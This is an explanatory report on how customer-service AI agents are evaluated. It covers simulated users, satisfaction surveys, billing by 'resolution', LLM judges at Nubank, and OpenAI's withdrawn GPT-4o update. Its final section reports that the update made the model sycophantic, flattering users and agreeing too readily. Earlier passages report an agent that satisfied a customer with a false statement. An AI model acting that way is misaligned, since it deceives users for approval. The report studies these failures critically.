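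A satisfaction score depends partly on who the customers are. In the simulations, conversations with anxious customers and with sceptical ones both had a pass rate of 38%, but the satisfaction model's ratings for the two groups differed by 1.2 points. A company comparing two agents on satisfaction therefore has to give them the same mix of customers.

The timing of the rating matters more. Yusuf Rossi was satisfied because the agent had told him something false. His rating accurately records how he felt when the chat ended, but he would probably have lowered it once the wrong shirt arrived. A company that wants customers to stay satisfied has to ask them again after they have seen the result, or check the order.

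## Simulated users in place of real customers

A company can't survey customers about an agent it hasn't released, so developers have a language model play the customer, as in τ-bench and the Amazon researchers' experiments. This *user simulator* adds a second proxy to the evaluation, which already uses a database check as a proxy for solving the customer's problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that the same agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, compared with up to 77.8% of conversations with a simulator.

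### What the simulator controls

Before the conversation, the simulator receives a private description of the customer. In one τ-bench task, the customer wants to change the desk lamp in an order to the cheapest one available, have any price difference go to a gift card, and find out how much money they will get back. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) reports the standing rules that accompany such descriptions in τ²-bench. The simulator must wait for the agent to ask before giving a detail, must not invent information, and must continue until it has achieved the customer's goal. It writes the customer's messages one at a time and signals when the conversation is over.

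The agent learns about the customer's wishes only from those messages, so the simulator can change the result even if the agent stays the same. If the simulator never mentions the gift card, the agent may send the refund elsewhere and fail. If it ends the conversation as soon as the lamp changes, the agent may have no chance to state the amount. If it gives every detail in its first message, the agent doesn't have to ask for anything.

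Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, tested how much the timing of information matters. Their simulated customers normally reveal a complaint bit by bit, depending on how the agent responds. When agents got the full story at the start, a model judge scored them higher on how they treated the customer, how they handled the process and how fair the outcome was. With gradual disclosure, agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint, a weakness that a simulator would hide if it revealed too much. Qwen3-32B made its first offer in the first turn in 92% of conversations, when it had seen only about 19% of the details.

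### People in the simulator's place

Two experiments in early 2026 replaced the simulator with people and kept the tasks, the agent and the automatic check the same. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports the earlier one.

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | Nine groups of about 40 (one had 22) in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria | 451 in the US |
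| Tasks | 18 retail | 115 retail, 50 airline |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulators | 50.0% | Up to 77.8% |
| Polite messages, people | 19.9% | 15.3% |
| Polite messages, GPT-4o as simulator | 39.2% | 49.0% |

Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. The 50.0% success rate follows from this selection, because equal numbers of tasks at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% average 50%. Across all 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.8% of the time with the same simulated customer. The five-point difference from people is weak evidence of how much simulators overestimate success in general.

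The differences at each level are harder to dismiss, though luck contributes to them too. On the three tasks that the agent had never solved with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. But an agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. On the tasks that the agent had solved 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Luck is less likely to explain this drop, because new runs of those tasks should on average move up towards 67.8%, but this result also comes from only three tasks.

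The clearest finding is that the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from the group of 22. A single score from simulated users can't show that an agent serves some customers worse than others.

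### An easier customer

Zhou and colleagues had three people attempt each of the 165 tasks and compared their results with those of 31 simulators. Most of the general-purpose models produced higher success rates than people did. Four models trained specifically to imitate people produced lower rates, which the researchers attribute to difficulty following the role rather than to greater realism.

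In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for identification. A participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same name and postcode in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The participant finished in eight turns and GPT-4o in three. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People also pushed back more bluntly. After the agent found the wrong flight booking, one participant just repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested what the agent could do next.

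Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. This is a plausible explanation of the higher success rates, but they did not isolate which of the simulators' habits cause them. They also told GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person by revealing information gradually, varying its tone and showing frustration. On 50 tasks, although the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, the average gap between simulated and human success rates across levels of difficulty grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

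The researchers also gave people and models the same survey about the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale two points wide. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for whether the agent had completed the task. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check.

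People who play customers are an imperfect benchmark for simulators, however. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% with the simulator. Some of those participants may have misread the task sheet. Real customers can also be vague or confused, but they don't rely on a task sheet to know what they want.

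Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by having GPT-5 screen out conversations in which participants did not play the role properly. The screening may also have removed the kind of confusion real customers show. If so, the agent would do worse with real customers than the 63.6% suggests.

### Leaks, inventions and abandoned goals

Changing only the model that plays the customer can alter an agent's score considerably. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests on all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jain and Sandhu tested seven simulators on 375 tasks with GPT-5.5 as the agent, and its average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. On retail tasks alone, it ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%.

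The most common fault was that the simulator gave information before the agent asked for it. One telecoms conversation began with the simulator saying, "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The task was supposed to test whether the agent would ask for these details.

Leaks like this barely affected the score. The agent's success rate averaged only 4.3 points lower in conversations with a leak, and in many comparisons it was higher. But among successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the simulator leaked information, so it received the same credit for less work. The agent solved 94.7% of the telecoms tasks whether the customer was Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini, although Sonnet followed all its instructions in only 47.4% of those conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 73.7%.

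Simulators also made things up. In another telecoms task, Gemma-26B wrote that it was turning off Airplane Mode on its simulated phone, but it never used the tool for doing so. Airplane Mode stayed on, and the agent still passed.

Abandoning the customer's goal was rarer but much more strongly linked to the score. When a simulator stopped too early or accepted an inadequate result, for example, the agent's success rate was 51.5 points lower. The agent's own failures may explain part of this link, since a simulator can accept an inadequate result only after an agent has offered one. A better test would replay the same tasks with a simulator instructed to stop early.

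Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria for these faults and judged whether simulators met them. It missed some faults. Of the 54 telecoms conversations in which the simulator failed to take a required action, 23 still met every criterion.

### Three tests of a simulator

A simulator can pass or fail three separate tests:

- *Resemblance*: it behaves as real customers do.
- *Instruction-following*: it sticks to its script, without leaking or inventing information.
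- *Ranking validity*: it puts agents in the same order as people do.

The simulator that introduced itself as John Smith failed to follow its instructions, but many real customers also give their name and number before being asked. A simulator that followed its script perfectly might be more disciplined than any real customer. A simulator can follow its instructions or behave like a real customer and still produce an incorrect ranking.

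Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, measured ranking validity separately, for people working with agents on websites, games and other projects rather than customer service. Six simulators replayed 351 real sessions with nine agents, and they compared the resulting rankings with one based on real users' reactions.

A simulator built on Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest resemblance score, 87 out of 100, but it put only 26 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did, a correlation of 0.44 between the two rankings. Another simulator, from the SimulatorArena project, scored 79 for resemblance and got 30 pairs right, though a difference of four pairs is too small to show that it ranks agents better. These results may overstate the agreement between simulated and real users, because the same model classified the reactions of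 both and could have made the same mistakes with each.

A simulated customer can be believable but still judge results poorly. In one replay, the customer wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered both image files, while another gave only written prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulator called both results "perfect".

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also introduced ten faults into simulators to test whether existing quality measures would detect them. Three sets of measures from earlier research each caught five or six of the ten. All three missed a simulator's bias towards one agent, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Their combined scores were higher for simulators instructed to approve broken work. The researchers' own measures caught all ten, but they had designed both the faults and the measures.

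### Why realism doesn't settle the matter

Some results are more encouraging. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then created a simulated "twin" of each person to repeat the tasks. The twins took about as many turns as the people and gave similar feedback on the assistant's design. Their decisions about whether to buy also matched well, with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1. F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases that the twins predicted.

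How impressive that is depends on how many of the shoppers bought something. If 80% did, a twin that always bought would score 0.89. Only about 2% of the twins chose the same product as their human counterpart, but this is also hard to interpret, because with so many products available, the same person might choose differently on a second attempt.

A simulator that doesn't match people closely overall can still predict an agent's success rate well. Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined behaviour, ratings and success rates into a single index of how closely a simulator matches people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 out of 100, compared with 76.0 for the best simulator. Yet the agent's success rates with Claude differed from its success rates with people by an average of 8.1 points across levels of difficulty, no more than different groups of people differed from each other. The best simulator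 on the index was off by 11.9 points, so a developer who chose it for its overall realism would have got a worse estimate of the agent's success rate.

It is also reassuring when a result holds up with a different simulator, as Bodhwani and colleagues' gap between satisfaction and success did. If two agents keep the same order with several simulators, the ranking is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. This is evidence that the ranking is reliable, but it can still be wrong because simulators can share the same faults. Suppose agent A asks good follow-up questions, while agent B does well only when customers explain everything at once. A might solve 74% of tasks and B 78% with talkative simulators, but 66% and 60% with terse customers. Tests with additional talkative simulators would keep ranking B first, even though A does better with the customers.

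Neither experiment with people can show how often this happens, because each used only one agent. To find out, researchers would have to give people several agents to use.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds. A small set is enough only when the agents' success rates are far apart. If one agent succeeds with 60% of people and another with 75%, about 80 conversations with each would make the difference twice its standard error. If the second agent succeeds with 65%, it would take about 750 conversations with each, or 1,500 in total, compared with 495 in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' whole study.

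## Surveys and resolution counts in live customer service

Once a company releases a support agent, it no longer needs simulated customers, but it still can't see directly whether the agent solved real customers' problems. It can see who asked for a person, who stopped writing, who came back and who answered a survey. Companies use these records to measure service, and some vendors use them to calculate bills.

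### What companies count

Five measures are common, and each can mislead:

- *Containment*, or the *self-service rate*, is the share of requests that the AI agent handles without passing them to a person. A customer who gives up may count the same as one who got help.
- An *assumed resolution* is a case that the company counts as solved because the customer has stopped writing.
- *Reopened cases* are those in which the customer comes back. The count misses people who phone instead, start a new chat or take their business elsewhere.
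- *Customer satisfaction* (CSAT) comes from a survey after the conversation. Many customers don't answer, and those who do may not yet know whether the promised refund will arrive.
- *Transactional net promoter score* (tNPS) comes from asking customers, straight after a support conversation, how likely they are to recommend the company. The usual formula takes the percentage who answer 9 or 10 out of 10 and subtracts the percentage who answer 6 or less.

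Changes in the tNPS don't reliably show how much customers' ratings changed. If a customer's rating rises from 0 to 6, the score stays the same, but a rise from 6 to 7 increases it. The score could rise by 37 points because 37% of respondents moved from 6 to 7, or because 18.5% moved from 6 or below to 9 or above.

Counting silence as a resolution is also misleading, because customers go quiet when they give up. Suppose an agent solves the problems of 600 out of 1,000 customers. About 5% of those 600 write again with another question, and half of the other 400 give up. The company sees 770 customers go quiet and reports a resolution rate of 77%. If it then makes its staff harder to reach, so that 80% of the customers without a solution give up, the rate rises to 89%, even though the agent still solves only 60% of the problems.

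### When a silent customer counts as resolved

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges its clients $0.99 for each "outcome" that its AI agent Fin delivers. Under the rules on Fin's help page, a customer can confirm a resolution with a reply such as "Ok thanks". If the customer writes nothing for 24 hours after Fin's last answer, Intercom assumes a resolution and charges for it. It therefore also charges when a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detected the frustration and passed the conversation to a person. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a marketing case study, describes a stricter rule, under which Intercom charges only when the customer confirms that the answer worked.

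Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period. The rule doesn't mention customers who phone or start a new conversation. Intercom also charges for some conversations that end in a handoff to a person, if the client set up the procedure that way. Intercom's *Fin pricing* says that, for online shops, a product recommendation can count as a resolution. The number of billed outcomes is therefore not a count of solved problems.

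When a customer stops replying, Intercom earns $0.99 if Fin has given an answer, but nothing if Fin's last message was a clarifying question. Intercom can therefore earn more from an agent that answers too early than from one that first checks what the customer means. Nothing on the help page suggests that Intercom trains Fin to answer early, but a client would be wise to check how often Fin answers without asking a clarifying question.

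Zendesk, a competitor, waits longer and adds a check. Under rules it introduced in May 2026, a language model reads the conversation after 72 hours without a follow-up and judges whether the agent resolved the request. If so, the conversation counts as a "verified resolution" and uses up part of the client's paid allowance; otherwise it is a "contained resolution" and uses up none.

This is a better basis for a bill than silence alone, but the model has only the text of the conversation, so it can miss what the raters missed when they were satisfied with Yusuf Rossi's T-shirt order. Waiting 72 hours doesn't always help either, because a customer promised a refund within five working days has no reason to complain on day three.

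Zendesk's older rules relied more heavily on customers' silence. It counted some automatic email replies as resolutions if nobody responded within 72 hours, without checking the content. One client complained on Zendesk's help pages that an out-of-hours message with a link to a contact form had counted as a resolution. A moderator recommended adding a "transfer to agent" step, even when no agents were online. In May 2026, Zendesk stopped charging for automatic replies triggered by its sorting of incoming tickets.

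At the same time, Zendesk loosened the automated resolution rate on its clients' dashboards. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the rate used to include only verified resolutions and now includes contained ones as well. Suppose a client has 1,000 conversations, with 450 verified resolutions and 150 contained ones. Its rate rises from 45% to 60%, although the agent hasn't improved and the bill hasn't changed. Zendesk warned clients about the increase and recalculated up to two years of past results, so trends on the dashboard should remain comparable. But a manager who compares the new rate with one on an old slide would see an improvement that never happened. Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* defines a good resolution as one verified for completeness, a stricter standard than the new rate uses.

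### What a survey leaves unknown

A survey at least collects customers' opinions, but only from those who answer. If 15% of customers answer and 80% of those are satisfied, the company knows that 12% of all its customers are satisfied (0.15 × 0.80) and 3% are not. Overall satisfaction could be anywhere from 12% to 97%, depending on how many of the other 85% are satisfied.

The width of this range depends only on the response rate. A company that surveys a million customers at a 15% response rate gets the same 85-point range as one that surveys a thousand. To narrow it, the company has to assume something about the people who didn't answer or find out more about them. If it assumed that between 50% and 80% of them are satisfied, the overall figure would lie between 54.5% and 80%. Phoning a random sample of them would also narrow the range, as long as most of the people called pick up.

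Comparing two agents doesn't avoid the problem, because an agent can change who answers the survey. Suppose each agent satisfies 60% of its customers. With the first, 15% of satisfied customers and 15% of dissatisfied customers answer, so 60% of respondents are satisfied. The second tends to end difficult chats before the survey appears, so only 5% of its dissatisfied customers answer, while the rate among satisfied customers is still 15%. As a result, 82% of its respondents are satisfied. The overall response rate also falls from 15% to 11%, which should make the company suspicious if it tracks that rate.

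### Filling in the missing ratings with a model

Some companies now have a language model read every conversation and estimate how satisfied the customer was. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, applied OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 8,880 support conversations from one month at a consumer-goods company. Customers had rated only 537 of them (6%). The rated conversations averaged 3.62 on a five-point scale, and the full set averaged 2.91. Based on the customers' ratings alone, the average for all customers could have been anywhere from about 1.2 to 4.9.

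Hong and Potteiger conclude that customers who don't answer surveys are less satisfied than those who do. This is plausible, but other differences could account for part of the gap. At least 432 of the 537 ratings came from chats, while the full set also includes phone calls, which were longer and more emotional. The comparison also requires that satisfaction be measured the same way in both groups. If the 3.62 came from customers' ratings and the 2.91 from the model's, there would be a gap even between equally satisfied groups if the model tends to give lower scores than customers do.

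The model's scores correlated with customers' own ratings at 0.65. The two differed by at least two points in 83 of the rated chats, or about a fifth. Hong and Potteiger show that the correlation would rise to 0.914 without those 83, but they acknowledge that removing the largest errors afterwards doesn't validate the model. The harder problem is that the model is meant to score customers who didn't leave a rating, and they could check it only on those who did.

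Hong and Potteiger also asked the model for separate scores for the agent, the outcome, the product and the customer's effort. These scores were so closely related (correlations of 0.84 to 0.94) that separating them did not help predict customers' ratings. A low "outcome" score may therefore indicate little more than an unpleasant conversation. Both work at Dimension Labs, which sells the software they used.

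*What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) covers about 70,000 support conversations and reports that a model's prediction of whether the customer was satisfied matched the customer's rating 91% of the time. But only 9.08% of the ratings were low, so predicting that every customer was satisfied would be right about as often. In 10,000 rated conversations, the model would find about 280 of the 908 with low ratings, miss the other 630 or so, and wrongly flag about 270 satisfied customers as dissatisfied.

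When the model gave a conversation the lowest score, about 86% of customers had also given a low rating, compared with 3% when it gave the highest. A company could use it to find angry customers to call back, though it would be a poor way to estimate how many there are.

### Nubank's card-delivery agent

Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, has published an unusually detailed account of how it moves from offline scores to live results. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five support agents. The main one answers customers who ask where their new card is. It looks up delivery records, asks about the address and can send a replacement card.

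To judge the agent, Nubank's team defined five things to check in each conversation. Three operations analysts labelled every conversation as a pass or a failure and explained why, and the majority verdict became the reference. The team then wrote a short prompt for a model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and improved it over about 500 rounds with a program called GEPA, which gives a stronger model, here GPT-5.1, the judge's mistakes and the analysts' explanations and uses it to propose a better prompt. The team set aside 30% of the labelled conversations for the final test.

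| What the judge checks | Labelled conversations | Always guessing the commoner label | First prompt | Improved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Collection of the delivery address | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Use of delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| Completeness of the resolution | 90 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

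The judge with the highest accuracy has the weakest evidence behind it. Its test set contained about 27 conversations, so 88.9% means 24 correct verdicts, while always guessing the more common label would give 21. Sampling error alone could put its true accuracy anywhere from about 72% to 96%. Gupta and colleagues report a margin of ±0.00 for this figure, but that measures how much the result varied between repeated runs, not how much it would vary with other conversations.

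Gupta and colleagues do not report accuracy for the check closest to what a customer wants, which is whether the resolution was complete. They also do not report how often the three analysts agreed with each other, although they describe a minimum level of human agreement as a requirement. If the analysts often disagreed, 73% might be close to the best that any judge could do.

The first prompt for the address check, about 12 lines long, failed agents for not collecting an address even when the customer only wanted to track a card or had already confirmed the address on file. The improved prompt runs to about 80 lines and first establishes whether Nubank is sending a new card to a new address. If so, it requires the street, number, city, state and postcode, plus one further detail such as a flat number or a landmark. Asking only for the customer's "complete address" is not enough.

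These rules make the judge better at checking whether Nubank's procedure was followed, but following the procedure is itself a proxy for getting the card delivered. The landmark is neither necessary nor sufficient for a card to arrive. Nubank has delivery records, so it could compare the judge's verdicts with whether the card arrived.

### Seven models that agree

Gupta and colleagues also had seven models apply the prompt for the card-reissue check, and measured their agreement using *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. With the first prompt, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had a kappa of 0, because the smaller model gave every conversation the same label. With the improved prompt, their kappa was 0.745, and GPT-5 and o3 had a kappa of 0.950.

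This is useful evidence that the improved prompt is clearer. Gupta and colleagues describe it as validation across model families, sizes and vendors, but all seven models came from OpenAI. More importantly, two models can agree and both be wrong. The labels in this test were split almost evenly, so a kappa of 0.745 means GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict about 87% of the time, but GPT-4.1-mini was right only 82% of the time. If both figures describe the same conversations, the models must have agreed on a wrong verdict in at least 5% of them, so GPT-4.1 repeated at least a quarter of the smaller model's mistakes.

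Using models from different companies might not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each matched those labels 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

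Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the formula is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

For the three leading models, this gives 1.4 independent votes. A panel of ten judges, five smaller models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. This figure describes how much the extra votes reduce statistical uncertainty, and doesn't mean that three or four of the judges could replace the ten. These tests used general preference data, so the correlations may differ in customer service. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern with written criteria, where the judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels.

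Judges can also agree because they share a flawed definition. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines a judge that looked for false statements by AI agents working in teams. The judge had penalised agents even when they were only reporting a teammate's false statement. Three new judges largely agreed with it (a kappa of about 0.7) when they counted every mention of a false statement, but much less (about 0.4) when they counted only what the agent itself asserted. Testing the original definition on more models would therefore have shown good agreement without revealing the error. Likewise, if Nubank's 80-line prompt contains a bad rule, seven models that follow it carefully will all make the same mistake.

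### What happened with real customers

Nubank compared ten new versions of the card-delivery agent with an older one in live trials. Each version began with 1% of the traffic and received more if it did well. The best versions raised the agent's tNPS by 37 points and the self-service rate by 29 percentage points. The agent's tNPS ended up ten points below that of Nubank's human experts.

The trials are stronger evidence than any offline score, because real customers used the agents on real problems. But the size of the gain also reflects how little the old agent could do. It could only search help articles and transfer customers to a person, not look up a delivery or replace a card, so for many customers the new agent was the first that could do what they asked.

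But a live trial doesn't solve the survey problem. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many customers answered the tNPS question or whether the response rate changed between versions. They interpret the rise in self-service as a sign that more customers got their problems solved, but don't explain how Nubank distinguishes a solved problem from an abandoned one. Counting the customers who asked again about the same card would help to distinguish the two.

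### Why handing over hard cases improves the score

Nubank measures tNPS separately for the AI agent and for its human staff. Gupta and colleagues point out that this usually lets a company raise the agent's score by giving up some self-service, for example by sending frustrated customers straight to a person.

Suppose 70 of every 100 customers have easy problems and give the agent a tNPS of +60, while the other 30 have hard problems and give it −40. If the agent keeps everyone, its tNPS is +30 and its self-service rate is 100%. If it hands the 30 hard cases to human staff, its self-service rate falls to 70% and its tNPS rises to +60, even though it hasn't given anyone a better answer. The handover may still be good for customers, so the company should look at the tNPS for the whole service, which rises from +30 to +45 if the staff get +10 on the hard cases.

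One of Nubank's changes was to detect frustrated customers and hand them to staff early, which probably removed some unhappy customers from the agent's score. But this can't be the main explanation for the card-delivery result, because handing over more customers would by itself lower the self-service rate, and that rate rose. The better tools probably let the agent keep many more easy cases while it handed over some of the angriest customers.

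The handovers also complicate the comparison with human experts. Staff receive the cases that the agent couldn't handle, and some of those customers are already annoyed. If the agent scores ten points below the experts, it could trail them by more than that on the same customers. Sending a random share of new customers directly to a person would give a fair comparison.

### Ten versions of one agent

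Gupta and colleagues claim that their offline scores predict live results. They plot each version's change in average evaluator failure rate against its change in tNPS and report a strong correlation. Versions 8 and 10 had failure rates 20 to 25 points lower than the old agent's and the largest gains in tNPS. Version 6 barely improved on either measure.

The paper gives no correlation coefficient, and ten versions are too few to estimate one precisely. Even if the versions were independent and showed a correlation of 0.8, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. They weren't independent, because each one reused much of the one before. As the team added tools and fixed faults, both failures and dissatisfaction would tend to fall, even if the judges measured nothing that customers cared about. Version 6 is some evidence against this explanation, because it should have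 done well if the versions had simply improved over time.

The team also used the judges' offline scores to drop unpromising versions before customers saw them. This filter probably didn't create the correlation, because removing low scorers narrows the range of scores, which usually makes a correlation weaker. But Nubank wouldn't know if it had dropped a version that customers would have loved.

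The comparison between the versions built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 is closer to a clean test because they differed mainly in the model, though there were also some changes to the prompt. The GPT-5 version did better with customers and failed less often on every offline check except conciseness, where it did worse. The offline scores therefore agreed with the customer results overall, but counting all the checks equally may not reflect what matters to customers.

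Nubank could test its claim more directly by writing down a prediction for each new version before release, and by briefly giving a few of the rejected versions 1% of the traffic. It would have to exclude versions with a serious fault, such as sending cards to the wrong address, from the live traffic test.

### The same method in five services

Nubank used the same approach for four more agents. In debt management, where the agent helps customers with overdue loans, evaluator failures fell by only 3.5 points and tNPS rose by 40. In credit-limit support, failures to use the customer's account details fell by 15 points and failures of empathy by 11, but tNPS rose by only 4.5.

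In card delivery, each one-point drop in the failure rate came with a gain of about 1.5 to 1.9 points in tNPS. At that rate, tNPS would have risen by 5 to 7 points in debt management, where it actually rose by 40, and by 17 to 28 points in credit limits, where it rose by 4.5. Learning how a proxy score translates into an outcome is called *calibration*, and a calibration from one of these services would have been badly wrong in the other two.

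There are good reasons to expect this. Each agent had its own checks, so a point of failure rate means something different in each service. The two credit-limit figures are also for individual checks, not an average of all of them. And an old agent that customers already liked leaves less room for improvement:

| Service | Gain in tNPS | Change in self-service rate | Gap to human experts before | Gap after |
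|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | 40.0 | +2.9 | 63.6 | 23.6 |
| Card management | 38.3 | +4.8 | 39.4 | 1.1 |
| Card delivery | 37.0 | +29.0 | 47.0 | 10.0 |
| Product explanation | 12.3 | −1.5 | 18.5 | 6.2 |
| Credit limits | 4.5 | +7.5 | 11.6 | 7.1 |

The "before" column adds each gain to the remaining gap, assuming the human experts' score stayed the same. The three agents that started furthest behind gained about 40 points each, while the credit-limit agent could have gained only 11.6 points before it matched the experts. This pattern results partly from the arithmetic, since the starting gap includes the gain. Still, a manager would probably have forecast the gains better from how bad the old agent was than from the fall in evaluator failures.

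Evaluator failures fell and tNPS rose in all five services, so the offline checks may be a reasonable guide to whether a change helps, even where they can't predict by how much. Five successful launches aren't enough to establish this, because a project whose scores improved while its customers grew less satisfied would be less likely to be included. To predict the size of a gain in a new service, a team needs live results from that service, and needs to recheck how evaluator failures relate to tNPS when the agent or its customers change.

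It is also unclear which outcome Nubank wants from its debt-management agent, which simulates repayment plans and helps customers choose one. A customer may be pleased with low monthly instalments and later miss a payment. Gupta and colleagues report satisfaction, self-service and a favourable change in how many customers returned, but not how many kept up their repayments, which would take months to observe.

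## Training a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings

Nubank used its customers' ratings to choose between finished versions of an agent. A developer can also use ratings in training, adjusting the model to earn better ones. OpenAI did this in an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update in April 2025, days after releasing it, because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the model was "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*.

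### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published two accounts of the failure. The short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more technical detail.

Both concern a stage of training called *reinforcement learning*. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

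A new signal can change which reply wins without dominating the others. Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the existing signals and a flattering one scores 0.6, while on users' ratings they would score 0.5 and 0.8. The honest reply wins by 0.2 on the existing signals alone, and by 0.075 if the ratings get 25% of the weight. But if a second new signal with the same scores also gets 25%, the flattering reply wins by 0.05, a reversal that testing each new signal alone would not reveal.

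OpenAI's explanation is of this kind. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

### Why the launch went ahead

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model before release, thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that could have resolved the disagreement. It gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update.

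The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it measured much the same thing. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If training makes a model better at winning approval, a test based on approval will show an improvement whether or not the replies are more useful. A better check would have measured something other than approval, such as whether the model's advice was sound.

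Accounts of the testers' warning differ. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the model's tone called the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead because users in the A/B test had come back more often. If this is right, OpenAI overrode a much more specific warning than the one it describes.

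OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, add an opt-in trial phase and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

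### How much the ratings explain

OpenAI established that it had added the ratings signal, that the combined update was sycophantic and that its usual checks had missed this. It was less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Training the same update with and without the ratings signal would test the signal's effect directly, but OpenAI reported no such comparison in either account.

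It is unclear how new OpenAI's use of ratings was. In its shorter account, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches models, but in the longer one it calls the reward signal an addition. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, believed this was the first time OpenAI had used such a reward, and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

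The problem may also have begun before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that in March Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The ratings may therefore have strengthened a tendency GPT-4o already had.

### Goodhart's law

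A measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it, a general problem known as *Goodhart's law*. The loss of reliability depends on the *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard a developer selects or trains outputs to score well on the proxy.

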